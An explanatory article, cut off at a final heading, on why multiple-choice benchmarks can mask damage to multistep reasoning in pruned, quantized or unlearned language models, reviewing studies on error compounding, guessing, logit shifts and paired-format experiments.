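# Why multiple choice benchmarks can hide damage to multistep reasoning

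## Test formats and the ways models are altered

Multiple choice benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions with listed answers, and developers commonly use them to check that a trained language model still works after they alter it. A developer may delete some of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) to make it smaller, store the weights less precisely to save memory, or retrain the model to remove its knowledge of a dangerous subject. A good multiple choice score afterwards is weak evidence that the model can still write out a long answer. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight MLP layers, about a fifth of all weights, from the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its score on MMLU, a multiple choice exam, fell from 62.1 to 59.1. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems for which the model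 writes a solution, fell from 48.4 to 0.0. The usual measure of such damage is retention, the altered model's score divided by the original model's, which was 95% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

### How a model writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, about 150,000 of them in the Qwen3 models. It turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block holds an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. After the last block the model multiplies the final vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, and this gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, $z = Wh$. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

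$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, sets how sharply the distribution favours the leading tokens.

A language model generates one token per pass. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. With either method, the chosen token joins the input and the model runs again. An answer of forty tokens therefore takes forty passes, and each pass builds on the earlier output, including any mistakes.

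Multistep reasoning depends on this loop because later steps use the results of earlier ones, and the model usually keeps those results in its written text, the chain of thought. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) reports that when a model with six billion parameters was trained to state the final answer directly, without writing any steps, its score on the paper's arithmetic problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

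### One question, four scoring procedures

One of those problems asks how many clips Natalia sells altogether if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The official solution, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, halves 48 to get 24, then adds 48 and 24 to get 72. Suppose an examiner adds three wrong options, so that the choices are 24, 72, 96 and 120.

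Scoring the item by the likelihood of the option letter takes the least compute. The prompt contains the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". A program then reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the model's choice. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, scored MMLU this way. The model has to tell the options apart and connect the right one with its letter, but it doesn't write anything. The correct letter only needs a higher probability than the other three, so the score is the same even if the model's most likely next token is something else.

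A program can instead score the full text of each option. In the common version, the cloze format, the prompt holds only the question, and the program appends "24", then "72", and so on, adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option $a_i$ given the question $x$:

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter, because the prompt doesn't include them. The model has to assign "72" a higher probability than "96", and it doesn't have to be able to handle lettered lists. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage. Most evaluators therefore divide by the option's length, and some subtract the log-probability that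 the option has without the question. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) also describes a hybrid format, which lists the options without labels in the prompt and scores their full text.

"Multiple choice scoring" normally means one of these likelihood methods, but the benchmark's name isn't enough to identify which one. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) applied both letter and cloze scoring to the benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag across 22 models. Such choices matter even for unaltered models. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models under two setups that differed in format, length correction, metric and how they combined tasks, and the two rankings were largely reversed.

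Generation with options shown keeps the list of options in the prompt but makes the model write its answer. It is the practical format for closed commercial models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot read, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) notes. *Global PIQA* (2025) uses it for models tuned to follow instructions and allows them up to 2,048 tokens. The model must write coherent text and end with a choice that the grader can find. On the Natalia item, it could do the sum before choosing, but because the correct answer is still in the prompt, it could instead rule out implausible numbers.

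In open generation, the model has no list of answers to choose from. It has to produce 24, add it to 48 and state 72 in a form that the grader recognises. Under greedy decoding, a suitable token must score highest at every decoding step. He et al. gave this question to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The original model and a version with four MLP layers removed both wrote out the two steps and reached 72. With eight removed, the output began with a sensible phrase about calculating the total, then turned into "your a year and your and your".

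Factual questions can be tested the same way, with shorter answers. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the model a passage, a question and the instruction "Answer in a few words", let it write at most 32 tokens, and marked the output correct if it contained the reference answer. They put the same questions to the same model with options shown and under likelihood scoring. This paired-item test isolates the effect of format better than comparing two benchmarks does.

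### Four interventions

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zeroed. In unstructured pruning, the zeros can fall anywhere in a weight matrix. The widely used Wanda method scores each weight by its size and the strength of the signals it multiplies. Another method, SparseGPT, replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with a sparse matrix $\widetilde{W}$, chosen to minimise the change in the layer's output on some sample text $X$, measured as $\|WX - \widetilde{W}X\|^2$. Under 2:4 sparsity, exactly two of every four consecutive weights are set to zero. This removes as many weights as unstructured pruning at 50%, but with less choice over which ones, so if a group of four contains three important weights, one of them has to be deleted. Developers accept this because some chips can use the regular pattern to run faster. *ACE-Compression* (Ning,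 Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both patterns at 50% sparsity.

Whole-layer removal is much coarser. The developer cuts out an entire block, or only its attention or MLP layer, and joins up what remains. The remaining weights keep their values, but every token passes through fewer layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) compares two rules for choosing which blocks to remove. Block Influence removes those whose output is most similar to their input, on the theory that they contribute little. The other rule removes blocks from the end of the stack.

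Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds them so that each takes fewer bits. Models commonly store a weight in 16 bits. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values per weight and shrinks a model with seven billion parameters from roughly 14 gigabytes to 7, ignoring some overhead. Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 possible values and shrinks the model to about 3.5 gigabytes. Ning and colleagues tested three 4-bit methods. They applied BitsAndBytes on the fly when running the model, and loaded ready-made quantized versions for AWQ and GPTQ. Some other methods also round the activations, the intermediate values that pass between layers.

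Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that a model without hazardous knowledge stays safer even when a user gets past its refusals. Their method, CUT, retrains the model to disrupt its internal activations on hazardous text, while a second term in the training objective keeps its activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. A misleading test can miss damage to abilities the developer meant to keep, as well as hazardous knowledge that survived.

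Ablation means switching off one component to see what depends on it. It can be the same operation as pruning, done for a different purpose. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers and then single attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer. Shrestha and colleagues warn that such single-layer results are diagnostic and do not predict what happens when many layers are removed at once.

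### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks recur in this research.

- MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Blind guessing scores 25%.
- HellaSwag gives the start of a scene or a how-to article and four possible continuations. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, generated the wrong endings by machine and kept those that fooled other models; people still got 95.6% right.
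- GSM8K is the set of 8,500 school problems by Cobbe and colleagues. Each takes two to eight steps, and graders normally check only the final number.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, held back for testing. They span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Strong models have exhausted it (Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4%), though small altered models have not.
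- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 programming tasks. The grader runs the model's code against unit tests, 7.7 per task on average. HumanEval+ is a variant with more tests.
- XSUM calls for a one-sentence summary of a news article. The model writes freely but has no chain of calculations to carry, which makes XSUM a useful contrast with GSM8K.
- WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-option questions. Li and colleagues describe a set of 4,157; the subsets that *ICCU* (2026) lists add up to 3,668.

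Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous. A high-scoring model may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that making a weapon requires.

### Why developers rely on multiple choice

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the multiple choice format in 2020 because generated text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. The reasons have changed little since. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) adds that the format suits almost any capability, that an oddly formatted reply cannot cause a wrong mark, and that no second model is needed as a judge. Multiple choice also takes less compute. According to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), likelihood scoring needs at most one run of the model per option,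 and fewer when an option is a single token. Generation needs a run for every token written, and *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) treats that number as far larger than the number of options.

Part of the case for multiple choice has weakened. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a second model compare free-form answers with a reference answer. Even small recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and a benchmark run cost no more than the multiple choice version. Still, multiple choice can need only one pass per question, which is a strong advantage when comparing dozens of compressed variants. Its use is also well established. Wen and colleagues describe multiple choice benchmarks as the standard proof that a compressed model remains intact, and *Distinguishable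 Deletion* (2026) uses accuracy on WMDP and MMLU to judge both what a model has forgotten and what it has kept.

### Three explanations for the gap

The altered Mistral may have scored 59.1 on MMLU but 0.0 on the other test because the multiple choice format hides damage. If so, the model has also become worse at MMLU's questions, and this would show if it had to answer them in its own words. To test this, researchers can ask the same questions and change only the format.

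But MMLU and GSM8K also test different things. Much of MMLU is recall, whereas GSM8K needs arithmetic, and an intervention might destroy arithmetic in every format. Shrestha and colleagues found evidence for this by giving models prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and measuring only the probability of the first answer token, so the models didn't have to write anything. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B still cut accuracy substantially on 200 such problems. If this explanation is right, a multiple choice arithmetic test should reveal the damage, and MMLU misses it because of its subject matter.

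Finally, the scores themselves may be distorted. Guessing alone scores about 25% on a four-option test and almost nothing on an open one, although Mistral's 59.1 is too high for guessing to explain. Formatting failures make open generation look worse than it is. On GSM8K, a strict grader accepts only a number that follows a set marker, while a flexible one searches the output more widely and, as Ning and colleagues observe, may pick up an irrelevant number. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". The pruned model still chose the right date from a list, so Wen and colleagues count this as a failure to produce a known answer. But 1427 is in the 15th century, so a more lenient grader might have marked the pruned model's answer as correct but less precise.

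## Why a correct choice can survive when a chain of steps fails

An intervention that damaged every ability equally would still tend to lower scores more on multistep problems than on a multiple choice exam. Small losses at each step compound over a long chain, while lucky guesses replace some of the lost answers on a multiple choice exam. He et al. add an argument about how pruning changes the model's logits, but it is only partly right.

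### Compounding

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the answer, it completes a chain of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Suppose an intervention lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.96:

| Steps | Original model | Altered model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| 2 | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| 8 | 92% | 72% | 78% |
| 20 | 82% | 44% | 54% |

When per-step accuracy $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.96, the success rate drops by 3 points on a one-step test and by 38 points on a twenty-step chain. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for length. The longest chain that a model completes with probability $s$ has about $\ln s / \ln p$ steps. For $s = 0.5$, that is 69 steps at $p = 0.99$ and 17 at $p = 0.96$.

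Compounding can't fully explain why the pruned Mistral scored zero on GSM8K. The longest of those problems take eight steps, so a loss of 3 points per step would leave retention at 78% or better. Even the eight-step problems would fall below a 0.1% success rate only if $p$ dropped under 0.42. A model with $p$ that low fails more than half of the individual steps, so compounding would explain little of the damage.

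The sums look different if every token counts as a step. On an answer of 100 tokens, a fall in $p$ from 0.99 to 0.93 takes the success rate from 37% to under 0.1%. But tokens don't all matter equally. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for $k$ key tokens, such as the numbers in a calculation, and for the other $n-k$, which grammar and the preceding text largely settle:

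$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If only 9 tokens in 100 are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the others never fail, the success rate is 91%, compared with 37% if all 100 had that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues present this account as a synthesis of others' results and say that nobody has yet measured all its quantities on one benchmark. It also describes healthy models, whereas the pruned Qwen's gibberish on the Natalia problem went wrong on tokens that grammar should have settled, which the calculation assumes never fail.

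The formula $p^n$ also assumes that $p$ stays constant, steps are independent and the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues state these assumptions and then test models on long tasks. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to make a plan. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. That drop implies an average success rate under 96% per turn, and the rate per turn did decline as the task went on.

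To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. Larger model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking before each answer had steady accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

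Earlier errors cannot cause a model's first mistake, because there are none before it. The chance of a flawless chain is exactly the product of each step's success rate given that all earlier steps were right, so a decline in accuracy along the chain affects this chance only if it occurs when the earlier steps are correct. Earlier errors do affect recovery. Models sometimes correct their mistakes, which makes $p^n$, the chance of getting $n$ steps right at a constant success rate $p$, too low an estimate of how often they reach the right answer. A model that copies its own mistakes will recover less often.

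Damage too small for a short test to detect can hurt very reliable models the most. In a version of the task with many words in a single turn, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy. If accuracy is the same at every step, that requires $p \approx 0.9999$. If an intervention lowered $p$ to 0.999, accuracy on a one-step test would fall by 0.09 percentage points, while success on the full sum would fall from 80% to 11%.

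There is also evidence against the shape of the curve. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models some 200,000 prompts for eight exact, repetitive tasks such as addition and list reversal. The formula $p^n$ fitted poorly. Accuracy typically stayed near 100% up to a certain length and then fell. Raju and Netrapalli's explanation is that small errors in the attention layers accumulate, and a wrong token appears only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has a noise parameter $r$ and a parameter $q$ for the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. With $q = 2$, accuracy on a task of length $c$ simplifies to

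$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

Suppose an intervention quadruples $r$ from 0.001 to 0.004. At length 20, accuracy falls from 92% to 46%. At length 10 it falls from almost 100% to 92%, and at length 5 it stays almost 100%. If this model is right, short written problems can hide damage too. Raju and Netrapalli didn't test altered models, so we can only guess how pruning or rounding would change $r$.

Readers also can't infer a model's success rate per step from a benchmark average. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, fail at a constant rate per minute that a human would need for the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord dropped this hypothesis the next year, after analyses found that failure rates declined as tasks went on. The paper notes that a mixture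 of easy and hard tasks can produce the same decline even if the rate within each task is constant. If half the problems in a test have a per-step success rate of $p = 0.99$ and half have $p = 0.90$, the average success rate is 63% at ten steps and 47% at twenty. A single constant rate that gave 63% at ten steps would give 39% at twenty.

### Guessing and flips

Let $s$ be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer. If it guesses blindly among $k$ options on the rest, its expected score is

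$$m = s + \frac{1-s}{k}$$

When $s$ drops, $m$ drops by only $1 - 1/k$ times as much. A four-option test therefore shows three quarters of the loss, and a two-option test shows half. Solving for $s$ gives $(m - 1/k)/(1 - 1/k)$. Dividing the altered model's value by the original model's cancels the denominators and leaves the chance-corrected retention, where $m'$ is the altered model's score:

$$R_c = \frac{m' - 1/k}{m - 1/k}$$

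Corrected for guessing, the pruned Mistral's retention on MMLU is $(59.1 - 25)/(62.1 - 25)$, or 92%, against 95% without the correction. The correction matters more with two options. On Winogrande, where the same model fell from 78.8 to 71.1, the correction lowers retention from 90% to 73%. Guessing inflates retention on both benchmarks, but it accounts for only 3 of the 95 percentage points between Mistral's retention on MMLU and on GSM8K.

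Correcting for chance still understates the damage when a model can no longer identify the right answer but can rule out some of the others. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and chooses at random on the rest, for an expected score of 70. An intervention then makes it choose at random between the right answer and one other option on 20 of those 60 questions. The expected score falls to 60, and the chance-corrected retention is 78%, although the model can now reliably answer only 40 questions, 67% of the original number.

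Average accuracy hides more when answers change in both directions, because flips from wrong to right offset flips from right to wrong. If a model answering 1,000 questions lost 80 correct answers and gained 50, its accuracy would fall by 3 points while 130 answers flipped. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in compressed models, whose accuracy mostly changed by 2% or less while flips could reach 5% or more.

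Some flips are noise. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and an intervention only reshuffles its guesses on the other half. Each guess goes from right to wrong with probability $\frac14 \times \frac34$, and from wrong to right with the same probability. Almost 19% of all answers then flip between right and wrong, although the model knows as much as before. A high flip rate therefore shows that the model has changed, but we need other evidence to conclude that it has become worse.

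Answers that flip from right to wrong can be offset only if enough wrong answers flip to right. The original Mistral missed 38 of every 100 MMLU questions, so many answers could flip to right. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has only one wrong step in a hundred that could become right. If a disturbance changes many more steps than that, almost all of the changes are from right to wrong, and these errors compound over a chain of steps.

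### How pruning moves the logits

He et al. studied the model's internal computations, which the explanations based on compounding and guessing don't involve. They switched off single layers in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the results at three points: the vector $h$ that comes out of the layer, the logits $z$ computed from it, and the probabilities $p$. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The vectors $h$ stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, and the logits stayed even more similar, but the probabilities fluctuated widely.

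The mathematics starts from a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits. For the logits themselves, a second-order approximation gives

$$1 - \cos(z, z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\|\Delta z_\perp\|^2}{2\|z\|^2}$$

where $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to $z$. The same formula holds for $h$. Since $z$ is usually much longer than the change, the similarity stays close to 1.

For the probabilities, He and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original distribution $p$ and the altered one $q$, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. Write $X_i = \Delta z_i/T$, and let $E_p$ stand for the average over tokens weighted by their original probabilities. The softmax formula then gives

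$$q_i = \frac{p_i\,e^{X_i}}{E_p[e^X]} \quad\text{and so}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \log E_p[e^X] - E_p[X]$$

For small $X$, $e^X$ is about $1 + X + X^2/2$. Taking the logarithm of its average to second order gives $E_p[X] + \frac12\mathrm{Var}_p(X)$. The two terms $E_p[X]$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{2T^2}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, because the variance is then zero. Otherwise, each token's change is weighted by its original probability. He and colleagues derive a similar formula for the cosine similarity of the probabilities, with weights proportional to $p_i^2$, which depends even more on the most likely tokens. The logit comparison therefore treats every token in the vocabulary alike, while the probability comparison depends on a few likely ones. This largely explains why the logit comparison looks stable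 when the probability comparison doesn't. The approximations matched the measured values closely in most layers.

An invented example shows how this can leave a multiple choice answer correct. A question asks how many clips Natalia sold in May and offers A) 24, B) 48, C) 72 and D) 96. The vocabulary has six tokens, and the temperature is 1.

| Token | Original logit | Change | Altered logit | Original probability | Altered probability |
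|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10.0 | −0.5 | 9.5 | 59.6% | 40.0% |
| 48 | 9.6 | +0.3 | 9.9 | 39.9% | 59.6% |
| A | 5.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.30% |
| B | 3.0 | +0.2 | 3.2 | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| C | 2.5 | +0.3 | 2.8 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| D | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Under greedy decoding the altered model writes 48, which is wrong, but letter scoring still picks A, the correct answer. The cosine similarity is 0.999 for the logits and 0.925 for the probabilities. The exact KL divergence is 0.079, and the approximation gives 0.077.

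He and colleagues observed something similar on real multiple choice prompts after removing eight attention layers from Qwen. The option letters mostly sat far down the distribution, and their log-probabilities kept a similar pattern, often with the same letter in front. He and colleagues attribute this to the position of the letters, since probabilities shift much less in the tail than at the top. But a low probability doesn't protect a ranking. The ratio between two options changes according to

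$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\,e^{(\Delta z_A - \Delta z_B)/T}$$

and this holds anywhere in the distribution. In the example, A started 2.0 logits ahead of B, and B gained 0.6 on it. A kept its lead because the gap was wide. The letters' low position may also owe something to the prompts. The examples that He and colleagues list stop after option D, without the closing "Answer:" of the usual MMLU prompt, which would normally bring the letters to the top. The safer explanation is that letter scoring depends on one decision among four candidates, often with a clear gap, whereas a written answer depends on dozens of decisions, and some of them are close.

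### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding would produce the same text without softmax, because the token with the highest logit always has the highest probability. In the example, 48 already had a higher logit than 24 before softmax was applied. He et al. identify softmax as a key mechanism in the collapse of generation because it amplifies small disturbances in the logits, but for greedy decoding this explanation can't be right as it stands.

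The size of the KL divergence does not determine whether the greedy choice changes. Halving the temperature roughly quadruples the divergence without changing any greedy choice. Reversing every sign in the table's "Change" column leaves the variance, and hence the estimated divergence, unchanged, but 24's lead grows and the model answers correctly.

Softmax amplifies the disturbance only relative to the length of the vector, which is the kind of change cosine similarity reflects. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that at temperature 1 the probabilities change by at most half as much as the logits, in any standard $\ell_p$ norm. In the example, the largest change in a logit is 0.5 and the largest change in a probability is 0.2. Softmax does matter for sampling, where the chance of drawing 24 falls from 60% to 40%. The effect on greedy decoding is larger here, since at this step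 it goes from always right to always wrong.

Under greedy decoding, a token changes when the disturbance closes the gap between the leading logits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how often this happened in 802 altered copies of 19 models. Every copy read the same text as its original, so histories could not diverge. The share of positions with a new top token grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, because the gap between two logits moves in proportion to the disturbance, while KL grows with its square. Reducing the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. At low divergence, 87% of the changes (in the median case) were swaps between the top two tokens, so small gaps between the leading logits matter far more than the size of the vocabulary.

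### Diverging histories

In open generation, one changed token can alter everything after it. He et al. compared the original Qwen model with a version missing eight attention layers as each answered the Natalia question. At the first step, which is the only one letter scoring needs, the two models were very similar in all three spaces. After that, the similarity of the hidden vectors declined gradually, the similarity of the probabilities dropped sharply, and the KL divergence stayed high at most steps.

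He and colleagues trace the later errors through the attention layers, which mix in vectors from earlier positions. Errors come from the missing weights, which affect each new token directly, and from the distorted prompt vectors, which stay fixed once the model has read the prompt. Generation adds a third source, the model's own output, which can drift further from the original model's at every step. Sinha and colleagues' experiment supports this last part, since wrong answers in the history lowered later accuracy even in unaltered models.

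A pruned model can diverge from the original, however, and still reach the same answer. With four attention layers removed, Qwen began its answer exactly like the original, "Natalia sold 48 clips in April". The original ended the sentence there, while the pruned model continued with "and half as many in May". Any step-by-step comparison from that point on compares different sentences, even though both answers reached 72. With eight attention layers removed, Qwen broke down into stray characters and long strings of digits, but its similarity curve can't distinguish this breakdown from harmless rewording. With AWQ quantization, the divergence stayed nearly flat in the early steps and then jumped, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to surplus text after the model had already answered.

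The number of changed tokens doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses either. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other method, Wanda, raised it by 4.8. A model can write "and" in place of a full stop without affecting the answer, but if it writes 48 in place of 24, it will get the answer wrong unless it corrects the mistake.

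## Experiments that ask the same question in two formats

Wen and colleagues ran their paired-item test before and after pruning. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, each with a passage to answer from. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages and pruned the model with Wanda to 50% sparsity, using 128 English passages as sample text.

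The experiment used several languages because a single pruning pass damages a model's performance in some languages far more than in others. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. One pruned model therefore produced many failures to examine, all resulting from the same set of deleted weights.

### Answers that survive only in a list

Wen and colleagues kept the questions that the original model answered correctly in both open generation and multiple choice. They then counted the "choice-only" questions, which the pruned model still answered correctly when given four options but not in open generation. These made up 28% of the retained questions overall, with 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model failed few questions in both formats. Lucky guessing can't produce this pattern, because a model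 that had lost the answers and guessed among four options would fail about three questions in both formats for every choice-only one.

The English figure probably overstates the net loss. Although 12% of the retained answers became choice-only, accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, so other English questions probably flipped from wrong to right. The 12% leaves out those gains because the retained set contains only questions that the original model got right. Some of the 12% therefore reflects answers changing in both directions. The Swahili loss is much too large to be explained this way.

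To compare formats with different starting scores, Wen and colleagues divided each drop by the accuracy that the format could lose. These relative drops averaged 0.21 for open generation, 0.10 for generation with options shown and 0.05 for multiple choice scoring. The multiple choice figure seems to allow for guessing: accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%, and 3.2 points is 0.05 of the 65 points above chance. On that reading, chance-corrected retention was about 95% in multiple choice and 79% in open generation. Showing the options accounts for 0.11 of the 0.16 difference between open generation and multiple choice, and not having to write the answer accounts for the other 0.05.

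Wen and colleagues argue that a uniform loss of quality would have lowered accuracy equally in both formats. That follows only if the model initially favors the correct answer by a similar margin in both. The original model got about 47% of the questions right in open generation and 90% in multiple choice, so it probably favored many of its correct written answers only narrowly. The same disturbance could change those answers without changing its multiple choice answers. The multiple choice score misses the loss either way, but the gap between formats doesn't prove that pruning damages a separate ability to produce answers.

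### Checking the lists

The answer options may have made the task too easy. Wen and colleagues took the wrong options from other questions in the same language, so a question about a date might include a person's name among the choices. They reran the test using the three answers spelled most like the correct one as the wrong options. Multiple choice accuracy was lower, at 85.0% before pruning and 82.1% after, but the choice-only share fell only from 27.2% to 26.5%.

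Similar spelling makes a date more likely to compete with other dates, but it doesn't make the wrong options plausible for the passage. The right answer normally appears in the passage and the answer to an unrelated question normally doesn't, so a model could score well by favouring whichever option appears there. Taking the wrong options from the same passage would make the test harder.

Another control tested whether a list of options helps only by showing the model what kind of answer to write. The model wrote the right answer 46.9% of the time with no list and 75.8% of the time with a list that included the right answer. Accuracy fell to 42.2% when the list had only the three wrong options, and to 32.1% when it had four unrelated ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from having the right answer in the list. This is convincing for most of the gain, but a list of wrong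 answers can also lead the model to choose one, which could mask a small benefit from seeing the expected form. The control was apparently run on the model before pruning, since 46.9% matches the original model's open generation score.

### Demoted and erased answers

When a pruned model stops giving an answer, pruning may have demoted the answer, leaving it probable but no longer first, or erased it. If the answer was erased, the model should also fail to pick it from a list, rank it far down among the possible next tokens and rarely produce it in repeated attempts.

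Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) had asked a similar question in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, which tested whether compression makes knowledge "forgotten" or merely "displaced". They rounded Llama-7B's weights to 3 bits, then trained either extra weights or prompt vectors, which are placed before the input and leave the model's own weights unchanged. The prompts raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 57.6% to 58.8%, and the extra weights raised it to 58.1% at best. Hoang and colleagues took this as strong support for displacement. But a gain of about one point is little evidence about the rest of the lost accuracy, and the prompts may have added knowledge, since they were trained on 41 million tokens of text.

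Wen and colleagues ranked the first token of the correct answer by probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. For choice-only items, its median rank after pruning was 3.5. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank was 17. Under greedy decoding, a fall to third or fourth place is enough to lose the answer. The measure is imperfect because different answers can share a first token and a correct answer can start in several ways. Still, a median of 3.5 suggests that pruning did not completely erase the model's knowledge of these answers.

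They then tried two ways to recover the missing answers on 100 questions per language. Beam search kept the five most probable partial answers as it generated text. Sampling drew ten answers per question, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. In Swahili, the pruned model got 39% of questions right with greedy decoding, which commits to the most probable token at each step. The correct answer appeared among the five beams for 55% of questions and among the ten samples for 74%.

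Wen and colleagues found that pruning lowered greedy accuracy across the nine languages from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a right answer somewhere in ten samples only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten samples contained the right answer for 31.4% of the pruned model's greedy failures and 19.5% of the original model's, averaged over five random seeds. Demotion predicts this difference, because the pruned model's failures include many questions that it could answer before pruning.

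Finding the answer somewhere in ten samples is only an upper bound on usable accuracy, though, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which sample to believe. The measure is also insensitive to damage. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, ten samples almost always include a right answer, and if pruning halves that probability to 0.3, they still include one 97% of the time. The nearly unchanged 57% shows that the pruned model could still produce right answers, but they may have become much rarer.

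Adding one solved example to the prompt also helped. It cut the difference between the original and the pruned model from 12.5 points to 1.0 in Arabic, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili. An example about something else can't restore a deleted fact, so the pruned model must still have been able to find many of these answers. But the example also shows the expected length and form of an answer. As with the Azores answer, the pruned model may sometimes have given the right answer in different words. Stricter matching and a measure of word overlap gave results in the same direction, though a correct paraphrase would still score poorly on both.

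Bengali doesn't fit this account well. It had the largest share of choice-only items, yet ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's greedy failures, and the solved example narrowed the gap only from 10.0 points to 7.5. Wen and colleagues suggest that some languages suffered a more genuine loss, especially where the tokenizer handles the script poorly. Evidently, a model that can choose the right answer from a list can't always produce it, even with repeated sampling or a solved example.

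The word "erased" is also a problem here because the passage in the prompt normally contains the answer. A model with no memory of the Azores could still read off the date of their discovery. In this experiment, pruning mainly demoted answers that the model got from reading the passage. Finding out whether facts stored in the weights behave the same way would require a test without the passage.

### How far the result extends

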